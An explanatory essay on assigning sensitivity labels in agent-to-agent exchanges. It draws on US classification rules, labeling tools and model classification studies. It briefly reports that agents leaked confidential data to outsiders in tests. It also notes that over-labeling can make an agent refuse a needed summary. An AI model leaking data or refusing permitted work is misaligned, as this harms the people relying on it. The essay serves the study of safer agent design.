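# Who sets the sensitivity label when one AI system sends a request to another

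## What a sensitivity label says and what depends on it

A sensitivity label is a short, machine-readable statement of how confidential data is, who may read it, or how much harm a task could do. Companies and governments have long put such labels on documents so that the people who handle them know which rules apply. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan work and carry it out with software tools. Labels have a newer use when an agent in one organization hands part of a job to an agent in another.

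A person who receives a contract from another firm can usually tell how carefully to treat it from the sender, the letterhead and earlier dealings, but an agent may have only the message and any label attached to it. More than 150 organizations support the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common standard for hand-offs between agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the four objects that the protocol standardizes: a task, a message, an artifact (whatever the task produced) and a card that describes an agent. The list does not include a sensitivity label. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, guidance for companies that adopt the protocol, makes implementers responsible, saying they "must be acutely aware of the sensitivity of data exchanged".

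### A draft contract and an email

Suppose a manufacturer is negotiating to buy parts. Its AI purchasing agent holds a confidential draft contract and asks a contract agent, run by an outside law firm, to summarize the draft for the purchasing manager and email an amended version to the supplier. A margin comment in the draft gives the highest price the manufacturer will pay. One clause quotes a price that a rival supplier disclosed under a confidentiality agreement. The purchasing agent is the requesting system, the AI system that sends data or a task to another. The contract agent is the executing system, which receives the request and acts on it.

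The draft needs a data label, a machine-readable statement of how confidential it is or who may read it. Sending the email needs a task-risk label, a statement of how much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Nobody can undo it here, because the counterparty is in another organization. According to Microsoft's *Recall an email message that you sent in Outlook*, recall works only when sender and recipient have accounts in the same organization.

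The two labels vary independently. Summarizing the draft involves very confidential data but little danger, since the manager can ask for a better summary. Emailing the counterparty terms it has already seen discloses nothing, but a wrong delivery date could commit the manufacturer to something it never meant to offer. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a similar separation in a design for AI agents that exchange nuclear licensing documents. Authorization scopes limit which operations an agent may perform, and classification labels limit which audiences a message may reach. A scope is narrower than a task-risk label, though, because it specifies whether an agent may do something, not how bad the result could be.

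An integrity label shows whether data comes from a source that is allowed to influence actions. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for AI agents, lets a request with public data go out if the recipient's address appears in the user's task, but defers the same request if the agent found the address in an email. In the contract example, the counterparty's address might come from the purchasing agent's request or from a footer in the draft, which the counterparty may have edited.

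### Who could set the labels

Six parties could help set either label. The first is the user, the purchasing manager who started the job. The second is the data owner, the person or body whose interests the confidentiality protects. The manufacturer owns its price ceiling, and the rival supplier owns its quotation. The requesting system and the executing system are the third and fourth parties. The fifth is the tool provider, which supplies the email service that the contract agent calls. The sixth is a gateway, software that may sit between the two agents, where it inspects messages and can hold or block them. Either company or a third one might run the gateway.

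Permission to use a document is easier to trace than authority over its label. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) borrows three roles from contract law for delegation among AI agents: the delegator, who assigns a duty; the delegate, who performs it; and the obligee, who has a right to the performance. Under the paper's rule, an agent may access a resource only through a chain of delegations that begins with a user who may also access it. The purchasing manager may open the draft, so the contract agent's access satisfies this rule. The rival supplier, whose price appears in one clause, has none of the three roles.

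### What a label changes

A label has no effect until some software or person acts on it. The most familiar effects are on who may receive the information. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* describes how an administrator can configure a label to encrypt a file, let everyone in the company edit it, and let a particular group in another organization only view it. Labels can also restrict what an AI assistant does with a file. If a user may view an encrypted document but not copy text from it, Microsoft's Copilot will link to the document but won't summarize it. A similar restriction on the contract agent would stop the manufacturer's request at its first step.

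Approval and routing depend more on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks between people and AI agents, proposes standing permissions for routine work whose effects are easy to reverse. In high-stakes domains, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a human or a third party approves. Less trusted agents could get tasks that need no background, but should not get tasks that need a lot of private background.

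Sensitive data also complicates logging. The manufacturer would like a full record of what the contract agent did, but that record may contain the ceiling price or the law firm's own secrets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the delegating side may have to forgo raw activity logs and accept anonymized progress reports from a trusted service. Microsoft handles retention separately, and a document can carry both a sensitivity label and a retention label. Someone therefore has to decide how long the law firm keeps the draft, because the draft's confidentiality doesn't determine that.

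Much of this system works only within one company. Microsoft says its Copilot and agents can read labels from the user's own organization "but not other organizations". The manufacturer's draft would still be encrypted when it reached the law firm, but a contract agent built on the same software there could not read the label that explains the encryption.

### Labeling too low and labeling too high

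Under-labeling means giving data or a task a lower label than it warrants, by mistake or on purpose. If the purchasing agent marks the draft as ordinary correspondence, the contract agent has little reason to strip out the margin comment, and the counterparty learns the manufacturer's ceiling before the next round of talks. It also learns the rival supplier's price, which puts the manufacturer in breach of its confidentiality agreement. If the task-risk label is too low, the email goes out without anyone reading it.

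This can happen without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three models 12 ordinary office tasks. In one task, which closely resembles the contract example, an assistant must email a meeting recap to an outside firm, working from notes that mention possible legal action against that firm. Nobody filtered the material beforehand, so what reached outsiders depended on the model's judgment. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of scenarios and the test environment. This is a strict standard, since a run fails if it misses one criterion. The models met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every configuration, but one miss is enough to reveal a ceiling price.

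People make the same mistake. Guernsey's data protection regulator, the ODPA, reports in *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* (2026) that organizations there still report emails to the wrong recipient more often than any other type of breach.

Over-labeling, which means giving data or a task a higher label than it warrants, causes problems that are easier to overlook. If the amended contract carries the strictest data label, the counterparty may be unable to open it. Microsoft advises against encrypting documents by default because outside recipients may lack compatible software or an account that the sender can authorize. The contract agent might also refuse to provide the summary, which would look safe in a log but leave the manager without it.

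If every step carries too high a task-risk label, the purchasing manager spends the day approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These were shell commands in a test environment, and Anthropic published the figures to support a feature that replaces most such prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to a manager who reads contract emails. The decline within sessions still suggests that approval becomes a habit. Users in ordinary work rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people do scrutinize requests when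 they are rarer and more substantial. A manufacturer that demands approval for the summary, the amendment and the calendar entry makes the manager more likely to approve the email without scrutiny too.

### Several judgments in one word

"Sensitivity" covers several separate assessments, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* helps to distinguish. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, including its complexity, its cost and how easily someone can verify the result. Three of the eleven matter most for labels. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes wrong. Reversibility is how far someone can undo its effects. Contextuality is how much background the task requires and how sensitive that background is.

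Tomašev and colleagues use drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and sending one outside as an example of an irreversible one. So the contract agent's work becomes irreversible when it sends the email, although the text and the data label stay the same. Criticality varies separately, since an email that confirms a meeting time is as irreversible as one that contains a price, but far less serious. Under their framework, a failed step that is reversible can go automatically to another agent, whereas a failure in an irreversible, highly critical task should lead to an immediate stop or a call to a human.

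A single score can hide these differences. Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions on a scale where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. Such a scale works for comparing average harm between two groups of sessions, but a gateway could not determine from a 5 whether to make a backup first or to wake the purchasing manager.

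The data label splits in a similar way. Baek and colleagues distinguish failures to recognize data that is sensitive in itself, such as a password, from failures to recognize that a particular audience should not have certain data. In one of their scenarios, an agent passes a customer's request to two partner companies. The partner that registers the customer may see the contract plan and payment status but not the name or address, and the reverse is true for the partner that delivers the goods. No single scale from "public" to "highly confidential" can express this, since neither partner ranks above the other, so the label has to list who may read each item. Access to the draft contract also depends on the reader and the item: the law firm may see the ceiling price, the counterparty may not, and the rival supplier might object to either of them seeing its quotation.

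Agents can notice that part of a message is sensitive but fail to check whether the recipients should get the message at all. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated workplace tests, some agents removed budget figures from a confidential email and then sent the email to outside recipients.

Contextuality connects the data label to the task-risk label, and this creates a difficulty. The contract agent could better judge how risky the email is if it knew how the negotiation stands, including what the manufacturer hopes to conceal. But a careful data label would keep that information from the agent, so improving its judgment of the task would mean disclosing more.

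### What each party can know

No party in the example has everything that a good label requires.

| Party | Well placed to know | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User (purchasing manager) | The purpose of the request and the state of the deal | What the contract agent's tools do |
| Data owner | Why the information needs protection and what its disclosure would cost | That anyone has sent the request |
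| Requesting system | Where the draft came from and why it is going out | The other agent's tools, memory and plans |
| Executing system | Which tools it will call, and in what order | The history of the draft and promises about it |
| Tool provider | What the tool does once an agent calls it | What the message means to the people involved |
| Gateway | The messages that cross it and the rules it applies | What happens inside either agent |

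The requesting system lacks information partly by design. Ghumare explains that A2A's designers assumed the agent on the other end is opaque, so the purchasing agent gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through. If the contract agent hands the amendment to a translation agent, the purchasing agent may never be informed, and the law firm may have commercial reasons not to mention its subcontractor. The tool provider could publish machine-readable hints about what its email tool does, but a hint that the tool sends messages outside the company would contain no information about this particular contract.

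A gateway has access to more of the traffic but less of the reasoning. *Kairos* relies on someone writing a policy in advance that assigns sensitivity levels to locations and parties. Once data has passed through an agent's language model, the monitor cannot observe which parts of the output came from which input, so it has to work out the labels again at the boundary. It could identify that the amended contract is going to the counterparty but not determine whether a new sentence in clause 12 paraphrases the margin comment.

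Both agents may also lack a fact that neither company has written into the request. For example, the manufacturer's lawyers may have suspended the negotiation that morning, or the law firm may also represent the rival supplier. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this in longer chains of agents. They call the range of instructions that an agent carries out without further scrutiny its "zone of indifference", and argue that a request whose harm depends on context can pass from one agent to the next because each finds its own step acceptable. They propose agents that recognize when a request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a human.

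The purchasing agent knows most about the draft and the contract agent knows most about the email, but that knowledge doesn't necessarily give them the authority to label them. The US government, for example, reserves the first decision to classify information for officials with specific authority. The purchasing agent has no evident right to decide how much protection the rival supplier's price deserves. It is also unclear whether the contract agent should have the final word on the danger of an email whose consequences fall on the manufacturer. Who should decide who may read the draft, who should decide how much harm the email could do, and whose judgment should prevail when the two systems disagree?

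## How US agencies decide who may classify information

US agencies have dealt with a similar problem among people for more than seventy years. Secret information passes through many offices, and most of the people who handle it did not create it. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) authorizes a small number of officials to decide that information needs protection. Everyone who later uses the information must respect that decision, though they may object to it.

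Executive Order 13526 covers national security information across the executive branch, except nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act. National Security Council staff began an overhaul in 2022. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that inspects agencies' secrecy programs, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that this work had led to no new policy by the end of 2024. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 reform proposal from the Knight First Amendment Institute, still describes a system that rests almost entirely on executive order. No amendment to the order appears to have followed by December 2026.

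### The first decision

Original classification is the first decision that information needs protection at a given level, and only officials with original classification authority can make it. The president and vice president hold this authority, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates. They can delegate it to subordinates, but only in writing and by name or position. Agencies must keep these delegations to a minimum. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations to the Information Security Oversight Office, covering 694 officials who could classify up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and four only up to Confidential. Officials who miss their annual training lose the authority until they complete it, unless they get a waiver.

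The official may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. The official must determine that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

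The official also sets a date or event that ends the classification. If neither is obvious, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive for longer. Officials can exempt information from these limits when they first classify it only if it would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

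If the manufacturer in the contract example followed these rules, a named person there would decide that the price ceiling is confidential and describe the harm that disclosing it would cause. The label might expire when the parties sign the contract.

An employee or contractor without the authority to classify may be the first to write down information that may be sensitive. That person must immediately protect it as the order requires and promptly send it to an agency that has both an interest in the subject and the authority to classify. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

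### Passing the decision on

Most people who write classified documents carry over an existing classification rather than make an original decision. This is called derivative classification. It includes extracting, paraphrasing or summarizing classified information, and it does not require original classification authority.

Derivative classifiers find out what to protect by checking the markings on their sources or a security classification guide. A guide lists the elements of information about a subject and gives the classification level and duration for each. An engineer who describes a new radar, for example, might look up its range in the guide and copy the level given there. An official with the authority to originally classify information at the highest level in the guide must approve the guide personally and in writing. That official must also be responsible for the information or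 run the agency's classification program.

This is already partly automated. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency tagged the contents of its consolidated guide so that staff could search them through an online portal. The Information Security Oversight Office recommends email tools prefilled with data on classification levels and sources, so that senders can apply the right markings.

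An original marking shows the level, who made the decision, which office it came from, when the classification expires and a concise reason for it. Derivative classifiers add their own name or identifier and carry the relevant markings forward. If they draw on several sources, they must list them all and use the longest classification period among them. Information stays classified even if the name or date is missing, and whoever uses it has to work with an appropriate authority to restore the omitted markings.

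The originating agency must also mark which portions of a document are classified, and at what level, and which are unclassified. If the classified part is small, the writer should move it to a separate addendum whenever practicable, so the rest can circulate more freely. In the draft contract, the margin comment with the ceiling price would go into an addendum, and the law firm could send the remaining clauses to the supplier. If the whole file had a single label, the firm would have to either withhold the clauses or reveal the comment.

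### Two rules for doubt

Under the order, an official who has "significant doubt" about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. If the doubt is about the level, the lower level applies. The first rule predates the current order. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* quotes it from the order President Clinton signed in 1995.

Security engineers, by contrast, usually treat unlabeled data as sensitive until someone shows otherwise. When two labels disagree, they apply the more restrictive one, which is called the stricter-label rule. They differ from the government partly because they worry more about leaks, since they can release a blocked message later but can't retrieve a leaked one. The preamble to the White House order also cites the public's need to know what its government is doing, which secrecy hinders even if nothing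 leaks.

The order is much stricter with people who handle someone else's information. An employee who suspects that a new document is sensitive must protect it while an agency decides. A derivative classifier who draws on several sources uses the longest classification period among them. Officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, and a leak does not automatically declassify anything. When in doubt, an authorized official making a fresh judgment is therefore expected to choose less secrecy, while someone without that authority who has to act in the meantime is expected to choose more protection.

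If the manufacturer's lawyer is unsure whether a delivery date is confidential, the lawyer may reasonably presume it is not, because the lawyer can find out more and will answer for the choice. A contract agent that receives the same date without a label has neither the authority nor the background to decide, so the stricter default makes more sense.

### Consent to pass information on

Originator control means that a recipient needs the originator's consent before passing information to anyone else. Under the order it is an exception, and an agency that receives classified information may normally send it to another agency, or to certain US bodies such as state police forces, without asking the originator. The new recipient must have official eligibility for access, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. The originator can require prior authorization by marking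 the document accordingly.

The default was stricter before the order took effect in 2010. Documents from before then still need the originating agency's consent for another agency to share them, unless the originator waives the requirement. The new default makes sharing easier, but an originator that forgets the marking loses its veto over most transfers within the country. Transfers to foreign governments follow separate rules.

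To respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an agency head may authorize disclosure to people who would not otherwise qualify, even if the information carries a marked restriction. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible and promptly inform the originator. The disclosed information keeps its classification.

In the contract example, this kind of control would apply if the law firm's agent tried to send the draft to a translation agent. A label that gives only a level does not show whether the law firm may send it. The manufacturer would need to state separately that any onward transfer requires its consent.

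### Challenging a marking

Under the order, authorized holders of information can challenge its label if they believe it was improperly classified or improperly left unclassified. Agencies must encourage and expect these challenges, protect challengers from retribution, and offer review by an impartial official or panel.

According to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges*, an agency must respond to a challenge in writing within 60 days or acknowledge it and give a date for its answer. If the agency denies the challenge, or has not answered within 120 days, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members are senior officials who represent the National Security Advisor, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives and the Departments of State, Defense and Justice. An agency head who loses there can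 appeal to the president, and the information remains classified until the president decides.

Agencies can add their own steps. State Department rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) provide an internal appeal that can take another 90 days before the case reaches the interagency panel. The Information Security Oversight Office encourages informal inquiries first, partly to limit formal challenges. Asking the originator informally may well settle more cases than formal challenges do, but it leaves less evidence of how often labels are wrong.

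### How often the system gets labels wrong

Nobody has a reliable count of the labels the system produces. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives 2017 as the last year with government-wide figures, when agencies made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative for each original. The Information Security Oversight Office then stopped publishing totals because agencies' data was poor and inconsistent. The office warned in its *Security Classification Update FY18* that reforming data collection would take several years.

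Changes in earlier totals are also hard to interpret. According to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016), original decisions rose 14% to 53,425 in fiscal year 2015, while derivative decisions fell 32%. A 2024 inspection found that the hundreds of classified documents one agency had reported creating were mostly email replies and forwards. The 49 million decisions therefore probably don't represent 49 million separate classified documents. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the volume is still growing at the Defense Department, which introduced a new system in November 2026 to help manage it.

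In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents during inspections of five agencies and found marking errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong duration of classification, or named the wrong classifier or source.

The 34% combines every kind of discrepancy, so it isn't a rate of over-classification. Inspectors check whether the level is too high or too low, but they also count problems such as a missing source list, and a document without one may still have the right level. The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The office aims to read about 1% of the derivative documents that an agency reports, plus three to five original ones where they exist, and four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets. The result is therefore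 weak evidence about the agencies that create most classified information. A missing source list is still a serious defect, because a later reader can't trace the label to the person who could explain or change it.

The guides had more fundamental problems. The office reviewed nine, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Two did not give a level for each element of information. Three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user, which defeats much of the purpose of a guide. At another agency, inspectors found a guide that met the requirements, but none of the employees they interviewed knew it existed. Four officials there held original authority but had not made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

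In fiscal year 2024, the appeals panel decided 14 appeals from people who had asked agencies to declassify particular records. Of the 33 documents involved, the panel declassified 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies' decisions on the other 7. It therefore overturned the agencies at least partly on 79% of the documents.

That figure comes from cases that requesters chose to pursue after an agency had refused them twice. Many of the records were old. One appeal concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961, and another concerned military intelligence about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The reversals suggest that agencies keep labels longer than an outside reviewer considers necessary. They don't show that the original labels were wrong, because information that deserved protection then may not deserve it now.

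Few people get that review, and it is slow. The panel had about 1,200 appeals waiting. It decided 14 and closed another 44 because they did not qualify or the requester withdrew. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years even if nobody filed another appeal. The Laos and Iraq appeals have case numbers from 2014 and 2015, which suggests waits of around a decade.

Challenges from people who already hold the information reach the panel even less often. It received one in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark the individual portions in more detail. One case is too few to tell whether holders are mostly satisfied, settle their disputes informally or see little point in objecting.

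### Why labels tend to be too high

Officials inside and outside the agencies broadly agree that over-classification is common, although none of these reviews measures its rate. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, made the problem a priority for 2025. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office calls it longstanding and systemic. The order's presumption against classification has not prevented it.

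One cause is that the standard, "damage to the national security," leaves room for very different judgments. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the State Department will often approve a document for release and the Central Intelligence Agency will insist that it stay secret. The institute argues for less secrecy and has an interest in such examples, but the defective guides support its complaint about unclear standards. A person with an unclear guide has to guess, and the cautious guess is usually the higher label.

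The two mistakes also affect different people. If a document leaks because its label was too low, investigators can start with the classifier's name on the first page. If the label was too high, the people harmed are colleagues who never receive the document and members of the public who don't know it exists, so they are poorly placed to complain. The order provides for sanctions against anyone who knowingly, willfully or negligently over-classifies, and agencies must remove the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of error. But the institute wants Congress to add financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and rewards for staff who successfully challenge labels, which suggests that it considers the existing incentives weak.

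A derivative classifier must follow the original classification decision, so one overcautious entry in a guide can cause thousands of documents to be overclassified, even though each is marked according to the rules. The doubt rules don't help much, because the person copying the label has no doubt to resolve. An outsider can't go to court over them either, since the order states that the first rule creates no rights subject to judicial review. The remaining remedy is to challenge the label, which takes more effort than accepting it.

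The same problem would spread faster in an AI system that copies labels. If the purchasing agent copies "confidential" from an old template onto every draft, the contract agent will repeat the mistake in each summary and amendment.

### What AI exchanges can borrow

The most useful idea is that whoever originates information has authority over its label. The manufacturer would decide how to label its price ceiling, and its purchasing agent would only apply that decision, much as a derivative classifier applies a guide. The agent would need a guide specific enough to leave few decisions open, and a way to ask a person about cases the guide doesn't cover.

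The contract agent would have to follow the label but could object to it. If it thought the draft was over-labeled, it would keep protecting the draft while asking the manufacturer for a correction. If it found a ceiling price in a part marked as public, it would withhold that part and report the problem. It would keep the draft's labels in its summary and list the sources, so that a later recipient would know where to send an objection.

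Other parts of the system depend on conditions that don't exist between two companies' agents. A US agency gives secrets to people who have already been found eligible, have signed an agreement and need the information for their work. The card that describes an agent under the Agent2Agent protocol doesn't replace that vetting. The agency's penalties apply only partly to agents. An agency can reprimand, suspend or dismiss a careless employee, and the prospect presumably affects how the employee behaves. A company can revoke an agent's permission to apply labels after repeated errors, but any deterrent has to work on the people who build and operate the agent, through contracts or the law.

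The common hierarchy may be the hardest part to replace. US agencies use the same three levels, share an appeals panel and ultimately answer to the same president. The manufacturer and the law firm have no common superior, and "confidential" may mean different things at each. Their situation is closer to that of a US agency handling information from a foreign government. Under the order, the agency can keep the foreign marking, if it is adequate, or assign a US classification that protects the information at least as well as the foreign government requires. The rival supplier's quotation could be treated similarly, with the manufacturer and the law firm each translating the supplier's restrictions into its own labels without weakening them.

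Speed is another obstacle, because an agency has 60 days to respond to a challenge and the contract agent may send its email within seconds. Two companies would have to agree in advance on what happens to the data while an objection is open. They would also need separate rules for dangerous actions, because the order classifies information by the damage its disclosure could do and has no scale for the harm that sending an email or signing a contract might cause.

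## Labeling the data and sending the label with it

Agent systems seldom have an official whose job is to assign a document's first label. That label usually comes from a less formal source: a label the data owner has already applied, the list of people who may open the file, a declaration by the developer of the tool that fetched the file, or a language model's reading of the text. Any of these could supply a label for the manufacturer's draft contract, and the labels might differ.

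### Four sources for the first label

The data owner's label has the strongest claim, because it records a decision by someone entitled to make it. If the manufacturer's lawyer has marked the draft "Confidential", the purchasing agent only has to copy the marking, as a derivative classifier would. The difficulty is keeping the label attached while software opens, converts and saves the file. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line tool for agents that tracks labels as data moves through a program and blocks flows that the labels forbid, a method called information-flow control. The tool stores each label in the file system alongside the file, so the label persists between sessions and the agent's commands can't change it. But each file has only one label for its contents, so a single confidential margin comment restricts every clause in the draft.

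Many more files have an access list than a label, because people have to decide who can open a file whether or not they think about labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a guide to adding labels to agents, lets a confidentiality label be a list of readers instead of a level. An email's list would contain its sender and recipients. A list suits cases where no reader ranks above another, such as when two partner companies need different halves of a customer's record.

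The tool server of GitHub, the code-hosting service, labels most material "public" or "private" according to whether the repository (project folder) it came from is open to everyone. GitHub's developers wrote separate rules for draft releases and security alerts, because a draft release in a public repository is visible only to people who can change the code, and security alerts are restricted in every repository.

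An access list records who can open a file, which may be more people than the owner intended. If the purchasing manager keeps the draft in a folder that the whole department shares, the list will include the whole department. The rival supplier's confidentiality agreement might allow only three negotiators to see its quotation, but the folder's settings would not reflect that.

A tool's developer can also label what the tool returns. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May an experimental labeling feature called FIDES for Agent Framework, Microsoft's software kit for building agents. FIDES lets a developer label each item a tool returns, or declare once that everything from the tool is trusted or untrusted. In Microsoft's example, a tool that reads bug reports marks each one untrusted, because strangers can write them, and then looks up whether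 the repository is public. The developer knows where the data comes from and can write the rule without reading any of it. However, the developer writes the rule once for every future customer, and has never heard of the manufacturer or its negotiation.

If the developer has declared nothing, Microsoft suggests treating the results of any tool that requires a login as private, and the results of any tool that reaches the outside world as untrusted. This rough inference will label some harmless data private, but it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to write a label.

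A language model can label text nobody has labeled, including a new sentence that paraphrases the margin comment. It can also label one clause differently from the next. But it has only the text and whatever context someone gives it, so it can't tell from the rival supplier's price alone that the manufacturer promised to keep that price secret.

### How accurately models classify documents

The US State Department has tested a model on real secrecy decisions. Classified records of lasting historical value are due for automatic declassification after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. Each year, the department's reviewers had to review more than 100,000 diplomatic cables, the formal reports that embassies send to Washington. In October 2022 the department began training a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, and later tested it against their decisions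 about cables from 1997.

Jeffery Charlston, who headed the review program, reported the results in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association. The model was correct in 99.29% of its decisions to declassify a cable, but in only 81.43% of its decisions to keep one classified.

The department then used the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. The model gave each cable a score between 0 and 1. Scores near 0 meant "declassify", scores near 1 meant "keep classified", and people reviewed the cables in between. On its first pass the model cleared 72,891 cables, kept 1,427 and left 47,218 undecided. After reviewers checked some of the results and data scientists retrained the model, the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, report how often reviewers agreed with the model in each round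 of checks:

| Round | Model's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First | Keep classified | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Second | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second | Keep classified | 405 | 58.1% |

The declassification figures are high partly because most of these cables were easy. The department eventually declassified 98% of them, so a program that cleared every cable would have matched the final decision about as often. The model did better than that, but only on the cables it was confident about. People decided about a fifth of the cables and accepted the model's decision to declassify the rest, roughly 97,000. If the 0.5% disagreement in the second check holds for all of those, the department released about 500 cables that a reviewer would have withheld. Some of those releases may have been harmless, since reviewers also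 disagree with one another.

Stehle and colleagues attribute the low figure of 58.1% partly to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, an error the department corrected. Agreement with human reviewers is the only measure available here, and it falls when either the reviewers or the model is wrong.

The department's reviewers also checked every cable that the model marked to be kept secret, but only a random sample of those it cleared with high confidence. That makes sense for an archive that wants to publish old records. The manufacturer would probably want the opposite, with a person checking everything the model marks as safe to send and a sample of what it holds back.

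The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the volume people had to read by 80%. The task suited automation unusually well because cables have a uniform format, the department had years of its own decisions to train on, and the secrets were 25 years old. A law firm's agent that receives a new client's contract has none of those advantages.

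Studies of original markings find higher error rates. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell sensitive documents from the rest in a set of 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. A simple classifier based on word frequencies matched the official label 99.0% of the time on the raw cables, but many of these still contained markings such as "(C)" for "Confidential" at the start of a paragraph. On the cleaned collection, without those markings, it matched the label 86.26% of the time.

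The best model in that comparison, a small language model called BERT, classified 89.14% of the cables correctly and found 86.66% of the sensitive ones. A follow-up by the same group, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), combined two language models and used a third to settle their disagreements by separately checking the whole document. This system found 93.54% of the sensitive cables.

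The hardest task is telling one sensitivity level from another. Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, trained models on declassified government documents with markings from Unclassified to Top Secret. Their best model correctly identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. They had little training data, and they caution that the human labels were uncertain. They suggest letting models consult official classification guides, as people do.

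The best models available in late 2026 are far stronger than these and would probably miss fewer documents. But a model that learns from official markings also learns the officials' habits, including any tendency to over-classify. Even a model that reads better can't detect a promise that isn't mentioned in the document.

Models may do better at labeling tools than at labeling documents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared labels from OpenAI's o1 model with human labels for 80 tools. Agreement was 0.9456 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the model gave low sensitivity to a tool that opens web pages, while the human annotators chose moderate because the tool could help with phishing. The paper recommends that a person review the model's labels, which is practical for 80 tool descriptions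 but much less so for every email an agent reads.

### A proposal to put labels in the protocol

Labels from different developers are useful only if other software can read them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a "server" offers tools and a "client", usually the agent's software, calls them. MCP lets servers attach optional hints about what a tool does, but it has no standard label for the data the tool returns. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that clients therefore can't reliably get the labels they need. It proposes making tags compulsory and allowing "unsure" as an answer for some of them.

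Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed a less demanding change in Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) 1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations". Morrow's November 2025 summary, in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025), describes optional markers for results that are sensitive, private, drawn from the outside world or possibly malicious, and a record of where data came from. Each item in a list of search results could have its own marker. Requests could carry markers too, so a client could pass on information about the data it was sending. The software running the contract agent could then block a private clause from going to a tool that sends messages outside the firm.

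The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026 still listed SEP-1913 as a draft. The charter set up a group, with Morrow and Reichel as facilitators, to consider it and similar proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. The charter also listed as an open question whether the protocol should have annotations on tool responses at all, and those annotations are the core of SEP-1913. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October 2026, doesn't include SEP-1913. Under the project's guidelines, a proposal has no formal status until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it.

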